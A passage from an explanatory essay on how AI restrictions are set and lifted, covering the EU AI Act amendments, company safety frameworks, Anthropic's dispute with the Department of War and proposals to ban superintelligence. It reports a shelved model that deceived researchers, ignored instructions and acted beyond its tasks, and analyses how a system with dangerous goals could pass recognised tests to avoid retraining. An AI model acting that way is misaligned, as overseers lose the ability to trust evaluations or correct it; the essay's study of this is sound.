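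The two lists have different amendment procedures. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can remove a use from the main high-risk list if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not reduce overall protection. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission must also review the prohibitions in Article 5 every year, but it cannot change them itself. Changing them requires a new law that both Parliament and the Council approve.

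### What the EU delayed, removed and added

The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the requirements for the main high-risk list from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Systems already on sale by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

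The regulation gives three reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, governments had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules, and starting on time would have raised costs. It does not claim that AI has become safer. Because the requirements had not yet begun to apply, the missing standards let companies keep selling high-risk systems that did not meet the requirements. If those systems had needed approval before sale, the missing standards would have kept them off the market.

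The package also permanently removed some burdens. It moved industrial machinery from the Act's main requirements to separate safety rules, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and simplified registration. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that create sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the regulation, such images are a risk to human dignity. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, described the ban on "nudification" apps as a key part of Parliament's mandate (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*).

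The new prohibition also contains a readiness condition. The seller of a general image generator breaks the rule only if these images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company may not sell a system designed to make the images, however well it works, and people who deliberately use any AI system to make them break the rule whatever safeguards it has.

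So far, the prohibited practices have been harder to loosen than the high-risk rules. The amendment procedure cannot explain this, because Parliament and the Council changed both sets of rules through the same law and chose not to use it to weaken Article 5.

The grounds for the restrictions may explain the difference, since a politician can cite costs to justify delaying a safety standard but would find it harder to defend delaying a ban on sexual abuse. Another explanation is that high-risk rules impose costs on thousands of ordinary companies, whereas few respectable businesses want to sell nudification apps. When a powerful group did want a prohibited practice, as police did with live identification, it obtained exceptions before the Act passed. A third explanation is timing, since most of Article 5 had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on technical standards, while the high-risk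 requirements had not begun. The separate procedures may matter more in future, if the Commission tries to remove a high-risk use on its own.

### Grounds, judges and outcomes

San Francisco adopted its facial recognition ban because of concerns about civil liberties and racial injustice, and much of the support for the other American bans came from the same concerns. Amazon halted its sales of the technology because no rules governed it. The EU based its requirements for high-risk AI systems on safety and fundamental rights. It based its prohibitions mainly on rights and dignity, with some concerns about accuracy.

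Neither San Francisco nor New Orleans set a condition for lifting its ban. Virginia's 2021 restriction required only that the legislature authorise use, and the 98% accuracy standard came with the later law that gave this authorisation. Amazon first limited its moratorium to one year and then removed the time limit. The EU allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements and permits live identification in listed emergencies, but Article 5 contains no test for ending a prohibition.

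City councils and Virginia's legislature decided whether to lift their own restrictions, and Amazon decides whether to lift its own. In the EU, companies assess many high-risk systems themselves, judges or independent authorities approve live identification, and legislators decide whether to change the prohibitions.

New Orleans ended its ban because of concern about crime, which probably also helped end Virginia's. San Francisco's ban has no expiry date, and nobody has gathered the votes to repeal it. Amazon extended its halt on police use of its facial recognition software after Congress failed to act. The EU delayed its high-risk requirements because standards were late and because of the cost to business, but it kept the prohibitions, which businesses did little to oppose.

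Opponents of facial recognition have mostly continued to make both readiness and categorical objections. The ACLU of Virginia (2022) argued that NIST's tests did not reflect police use and, in the same letter, called the software "inherently authoritarian". Selinger and Hartzog had argued from the start for a ban regardless of accuracy. Amazon gave no new reason when it extended its halt, and the EU kept its earlier grounds when it added a prohibition based on dignity.

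## Limits AI companies set on their own models

Like Amazon, which halted police sales of its facial recognition, the developers of large AI models have set many limits on their own products. Most are readiness restrictions, but a few began as pledges never to take part in certain uses. Companies have since loosened limits of both kinds, usually citing competition or the needs of governments rather than better safety.

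### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write plausible paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", according to a statement quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). One fear was that people would generate fake news with it, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI first released a version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

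OpenAI's readiness objection was about society, since the company was concerned that people would misuse a model that worked well. It set no measure of misuse and no threshold. In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model in a few months, though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan. Release was therefore the default, and anyone who wanted a longer wait had to justify it.

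In those nine months, OpenAI saw no strong sign of misuse, but it also found that readers considered the model's writing convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Other developers had meanwhile released larger models, so holding GPT-2 back prevented less than it had in February. OpenAI acknowledged this, but said it had kept to its original schedule to give other developers a test case of a staged release.

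### How an if-then commitment works

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules in advance instead of leaving decisions until each model appeared. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul each promised to publish one.

These frameworks consist mainly of if-then commitments. The company first describes a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Staff then test for that ability, perhaps by checking whether people plan better with the model than with the internet alone. If the model has the ability, or the tests cannot rule it out, the company must have certain safeguards. For this threshold, they include software that blocks dangerous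 questions and answers, and security against theft of the model. If the safeguards are missing, the company must not release the model, and under the strictest version it must also stop training more powerful ones.

The tests have to come early enough to leave time for this. Anthropic's first policy required them at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. They were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from becoming dangerous. Testing at every fourfold increase would put at least one test within that margin.

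Anthropic did not fully follow this part of its policy. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed little risk, and rewrote the policy to drop the sixfold requirement and allow six months between rounds instead of three.

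The commitment did produce safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological weapons threshold. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but a company that must meet a standard within days is badly placed to decide how strict it should be.

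### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered both development and deployment. The 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

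Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, says that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but commits only to a shorter list that it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

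None of these reasons was that the models had become safer. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, and that this took more subjective judgement than it would like. In the policy, Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of problems that keeping it might cause later.

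Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The delay can therefore end because a competitor has caught up, even if nobody has made the case for safety. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a close competitor can't make that case, although an April revision clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should.

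The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and published each change. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and people who relied on this one had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

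### A threshold met on expected progress

The threshold for automated research concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

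In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress at its usual rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without them. AI would have doubled the pace in that case, but Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress might simply remain steady.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined non-public data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days later, on 9 November, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for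 its share offering, the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that this finding was "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Acting on expected progress is sensible when safeguards take months to build, because a company that waited for proof would start too late. The announcement also appeared to go against Anthropic's commercial interest. But investors can sue a company for hiding a risk from them in a prospectus, so the law may have encouraged more candour than the safety policy alone would have.

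Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic would have needed the required safeguards in place before training or deploying models beyond such a threshold. The current policy requires less. Anthropic must work on ambitious security projects, keep detailed logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish reports on the risks, with an outside review. It does not have to stop unless one of the two competitor scenarios applies.

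In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough.

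### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model that it had planned to launch in October 2026 and expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

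This restriction was clearly about alignment, since OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour and not to what users might do with it. It is also evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss to keep its own standard. However, the restriction applied to one model, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The successor may simply have behaved better, but to be sure that the standard had not changed, outsiders would need to know the pass mark for both models and how the company chose its tests.

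Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. The public was protected because OpenAI's managers chose to act on a bad result, and nothing in Jackson's account suggests that anyone could have forced them to.

### Pledges stated as principles

In June 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google set no condition for ending either pledge, though it said the list might evolve.

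Google removed the list in February 2025. Its new principles commit it to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, which replaces the prohibition with a test close to b > p × L. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

OpenAI made a similar change in January 2024, when it removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policies. The new version still forbade people to use its models to develop weapons or harm others. The company said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to protect software from attack. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms manufacturer Anduril to improve defences against drones.

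Neither pledge contained a technical condition, so none had been met. Mostly, the companies' situation had changed. In 2018 Google could calm its staff by giving up a small military contract. By mid-2025 the Pentagon was awarding AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rivalry with China had also made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley, so some managers may sincerely have changed their minds.

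Google's pledge ended in a single revision, as the theory of categorical objections predicts. It had lasted more than six years, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half. But for most of that time Google had little to gain from breaking its pledge, whereas Anthropic's promise threatened its main business, so the comparison does not show that principles last longer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

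Anthropic was the first developer of advanced models to deploy them on the US government's classified networks. The armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the term "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court ruling. On 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term.

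Amodei refused on 26 February. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He warned that AI could take the scattered records the government already buys and combine them, automatically and on a massive scale, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

His objection to fully autonomous weapons was much narrower. He thought they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The weapons would also need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. He had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. Anthropic made no such offer on surveillance, so it was trying to remove the grounds for only one of its refusals.

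The Department could answer his objection about reliability by testing the weapons, as its own directive already requires, and then dispute who should judge the results. To answer his objection to surveillance, it would have to argue that the practice was compatible with democracy or that it did not intend to engage in it.

The Department mostly raised a different objection, that a supplier wanted to set limits beyond those in the law. This objection applied equally to both refusals. A spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. According to Amodei, officials threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. He pointed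 out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

The Department carried out the first two threats. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later officials ordered its removal within 180 days. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI had announced an agreement to supply the Department's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Requiring human responsibility is weaker than requiring a human to decide to strike each target, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses targets by itself.

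Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Eastman, in a commentary sympathetic to Hegseth, reads the ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, 2026).

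On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

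Anthropic has kept both limits but lost a customer that can buy from its competitors. The government punished the refusal based on principle and the refusal based on reliability in the same way, so the stated grounds made no visible difference to the outcome. The grounds could still matter if AI becomes reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, because that would undercut only the refusal based on reliability.

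### The company as judge of its own limits

A company that limits its own models sets the condition for lifting the limit, decides whether it has met that condition, and profits when the limit lifts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the assessment's argument depends heavily on the risks that rivals are taking anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve it. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, as METR did, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

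The conflict of interest would exist even if everyone involved were honest about the risk. Suppose releasing a model would be worth 10 to the company and 10 to its users, but carried a 1% chance of a disaster causing 5,000 in damage. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the total benefit of 20, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company would bear only 5% of the damage, because it would go bankrupt or nobody could prove it was responsible, its own expected loss is 2.5, and it gains by releasing the model.

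Holding a model back does not always hurt the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped after it announced its six-week delay. Investors may have thought that caution would prevent an expensive accident, or that six weeks hardly mattered. A single day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a two-year pause.

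The companies' main reply is that one developer stopping alone would not make anyone safer. Suppose three developers run yearly risks of 1%, 2% and 4% of causing a catastrophe, about 7% in total. If the most careful one stops, and its customers and staff move to the most reckless one and raise its risk to 6%, the total rises to about 8%. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but the company that wants to continue estimates them itself, and any developer that believes it is more careful than the others can make the same argument. OpenAI's framework has had a similar provision since April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

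Companies also argue that they learn by deploying. Real users do things testers never thought of, so a gradual release can reveal failures that laboratory tests would not. This argument is good for harms that start small and are easy to reverse. It is weaker for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. It is also weaker when the developer has published the model's parameters, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because nobody can recall the copies.

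Some laws now build on the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law makes it harder for a developer to quietly ignore a commitment, but the developer still writes the framework and may weaken it as long as it publishes a justification. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends going further and having third parties decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

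### Grounds, judges and outcomes

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved badly in tests. Anthropic's scaling policy is also based on safety. Google's 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue and OpenAI's ban on military use were stated as principles. When Anthropic refused the Department of War, it gave one readiness objection and one categorical objection.

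OpenAI planned to release GPT-2 in full unless evidence of harm appeared. Anthropic's scaling policy once made further training conditional on safeguards, and now does so only in certain competitive situations. The pledges on military use included no conditions for lifting them. Amodei would accept fully autonomous weapons once they were reliable and properly overseen, but he did not say how either would be measured.

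The companies judged their own conditions in every case. Outside evaluators have gained some access, though no power to decide.

OpenAI lifted its restriction on GPT-2 on schedule, after other developers had released larger models. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of competition, and companies dropped their military pledges, probably because of competition and government demand. Anthropic has kept its two limits on military use because it has so far accepted the loss of Pentagon business.

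Anthropic still defends its scaling policy on safety grounds, but now argues that the world could become less safe if only one company paused. Google replaced a list of forbidden uses with a comparison of benefits and risks, and OpenAI kept a narrower ban on weapons and harm. In the dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic added legal arguments about the Secretary's powers to the two grounds it gave in February.

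## Proposals to halt or ban superintelligence

One AI company cannot stop its rivals, so campaigners have asked for halts that would bind every developer. In 2023 they wanted a six-month pause. By 2026 many wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, and two members of the US Congress had proposed a permanent one. Most of these proposals rest on readiness objections, but their conditions for lifting a halt are so demanding that it could last for decades.

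### The six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, asked all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. If developers did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared protocols to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter set both a minimum period and a safety standard, but it did not specify what should happen if six months passed and nobody had met the standard.

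The question never arose, because no major developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July 2023. In September Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He said their executives were trapped in a "race to the bottom". By then more than 30,000 people had signed, and the institute was calling for regulation (Future of Life Institute, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023). By March 2024 Google and Anthropic had announced models that they said outperformed GPT-4.

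### What would lift a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and wide agreement among scientists that this "will be done safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people soon signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

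The safety condition is technical and requires scientists to agree that developers can rely on the system's goals and keep it under control. The word "will" makes this condition stricter, because proof that someone could build superintelligence safely would not show that a hurried company would use the safe method. The buy-in condition is political, and either condition could be met without the other. People might believe that a superintelligence was safe but reject it because they expected to lose their jobs, or they might welcome one that most scientists distrusted.

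The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the statement as a call to wait. That is the most natural reading, but someone who wants a permanent ban can also sign. Both conditions must hold before the prohibition is lifted, but the text does not commit signatories to lifting it once they do.

A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations had issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and to enforce them. The organisers emphasised the loss of human control rather than extinction because they thought mentioning extinction would deter heads of state from signing. A red line normally has no condition for lifting it, but people can support one on either readiness or categorical grounds. For example, they might support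 a ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission because nobody can yet contain the copies, or because they think machines should never have that power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. This is still a readiness objection, since it depends on the methods. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

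Their colleagues have drafted a treaty to enforce such a delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. People could keep using existing models. The researchers suggest lifting the restrictions once the field of alignment has a years-long record of solving its problems, experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They would also want a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

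The draft treaty has no end date, and amending it requires the consent of every member of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. Either government could therefore keep the halt in place by itself, even if scientists were satisfied.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban would be permanent and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A separate pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a review process.

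The ban is categorical, but its supporters mostly do not give categorical reasons for it. Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders admit they are losing control. A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", although the bill's ban is permanent. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that only matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, so a court might decide that it covers models already on sale.

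In March, Sanders (2026) introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The condition for lifting the halt was purely political, since legislators could meet it by passing a law they considered adequate.

### Why readiness is hard to certify

The 3/n rule for estimating failure rates assumes that a technology behaves in tests as it does in use. A superintelligence with dangerous goals would have a reason to behave well in tests, because developers would retrain or delete it if it failed.

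Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a new system has such goals. If it does, it passes every test it recognises and fails the rest. If it fails to recognise 1 test in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and a perfect score should reduce the experts' estimate from 10% to about 4%. A perfect score is weaker evidence when the system is more capable, because it recognises more of the tests. If it misses only 1 in 100,000, it has a 99% chance of passing all 1,000, and a perfect score should reduce the estimate only to 9.9%.

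Researchers could try to avoid this problem by examining a system's internal workings instead of its behavior. Scher and colleagues think these systems are currently too opaque for that. Nobody can identify a goal by inspecting a model's billions or trillions of parameters, or insert one by editing them.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, as they have with aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method would not work for superintelligence because the worst failure would leave nobody able to correct it. Tests on weaker systems help less than they might, because a system that cannot seize power never has to choose whether to do so. Developers would have to extrapolate from such systems to the first one that could.

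The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, says that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. The institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work. But Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026, adds that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

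### Who would declare a consensus?

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Governments could give such a panel the task, and it could ask experts whether superintelligence would now be built safely and controllably.

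The panel would first have to choose the experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. These people know the systems best, but many would profit if the prohibition ended. If the panel surveyed all 5,000 and 1,000 independent scientists, and 80% of the company researchers but only 20% of the independent scientists said yes, it could report that 70% were in favour (4,200 of 6,000).

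Even with a fair sample, a yes-or-no question does not measure how worried people are. Suppose the 70% who say yes each put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, while the 30% who say no put it at 50%. The median estimate is 1%, but the average is about 16%. A panel might lift the prohibition if it used the median, but probably not if it used the average.

In a 2023 survey, according to Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% gave a lower figure, but they did not necessarily consider superintelligence safe, since a lower figure could still be 9%.

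Few scientists would call a 70–30 majority a broad consensus. It would be especially weak support for an irreversible decision if the dissenters could describe a specific way for the system to fail and nobody had ruled it out. But if the threshold were 95% and 6% of experts opposed superintelligence on principle, those experts could block it forever while the panel continued to describe its condition as scientific.

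### Objections to creating a successor

Some people would oppose superintelligence even if every expert agreed that it was safe. They think humanity should not create its own successor, or should not surrender control of its future to anything, however benevolent. A superintelligence might govern wisely, cure diseases and make everyone rich, yet leave people with no important decisions to make. An objection to that arrangement is categorical, because better alignment would not answer it.

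The 2023 letter asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The Future of Life Institute's 2025 announcement of the statement, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, listed the erosion of dignity and human control beside the risk of extinction. The statement's conditions mention neither dignity nor the replacement of humans, which probably helped people with different beliefs to sign it.

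Some religious and humanist bodies have rejected certain roles for AI on principle. In January 2025, two Vatican offices warned in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI, that people might turn to AI as a substitute for God, which would be idolatry. That July, Humanists International, a federation of non-religious groups, declared in Luxembourg that AI must never displace human judgement and that humans must continue to make the decisions that deeply affect people's lives. A superintelligence that only gave advice might satisfy both texts, so neither is a call for a permanent ban on building one.

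The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not resist it. Public reason, the principle that rules imposed on people must be justified by reasons they could accept, counts against imposing his view on others, since people who want humanity to continue could not accept any reason for being replaced. The principle less clearly supports a permanent ban, because a dying patient might reasonably prefer a cure from superintelligence to human self-government.

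Whether the objection to surrendering control is categorical depends on what counts as surrender. People already let pilots, surgeons and central banks make decisions for them, and they can withdraw that authority. If they could also withdraw it from a superintelligence, they would not have surrendered control. Whether anyone could overrule a system much cleverer than its overseers is a technical question, so someone who would accept revocable authority has a readiness objection. Only someone who would reject even revocable authority, or who objects to the system's existence, has a categorical objection.

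### The cost of delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped publicize its dangers, has made the most detailed case against a long halt. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million in ten years, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. In the inequality b > p × L, the benefit (b) is so large that even a high probability of disaster (p) could be acceptable.

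His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the assumption that success would end ageing. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

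Bostrom then allows for waiting while research reduces the risk. The model recommends launching once the risk falls to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after success (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 19%. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so waiting would lose about as many lives as it saved, on average. The best delay is about nine years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%.

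He also expects research to go fastest once a capable system exists, because scientists can then study that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to build one and pausing briefly before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. But he stresses that the models alone do not justify any policy.

The main reply to the models in Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is that they count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that this could justify very long delays if they made survival more likely. He leaves that perspective for future work. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader added that ordinary people also want the world not to end, which a calculation of life-years leaves out.

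Bostrom notes that x in the simple model can stand for the share of the population that dies. Under the model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would then be justified, because the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56, but few people would accept that conclusion. Unlike a surgical patient, who accepts the risk for herself, a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, which is why many campaigners also demand public consent.

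### Rivals and conditions that nobody can meet

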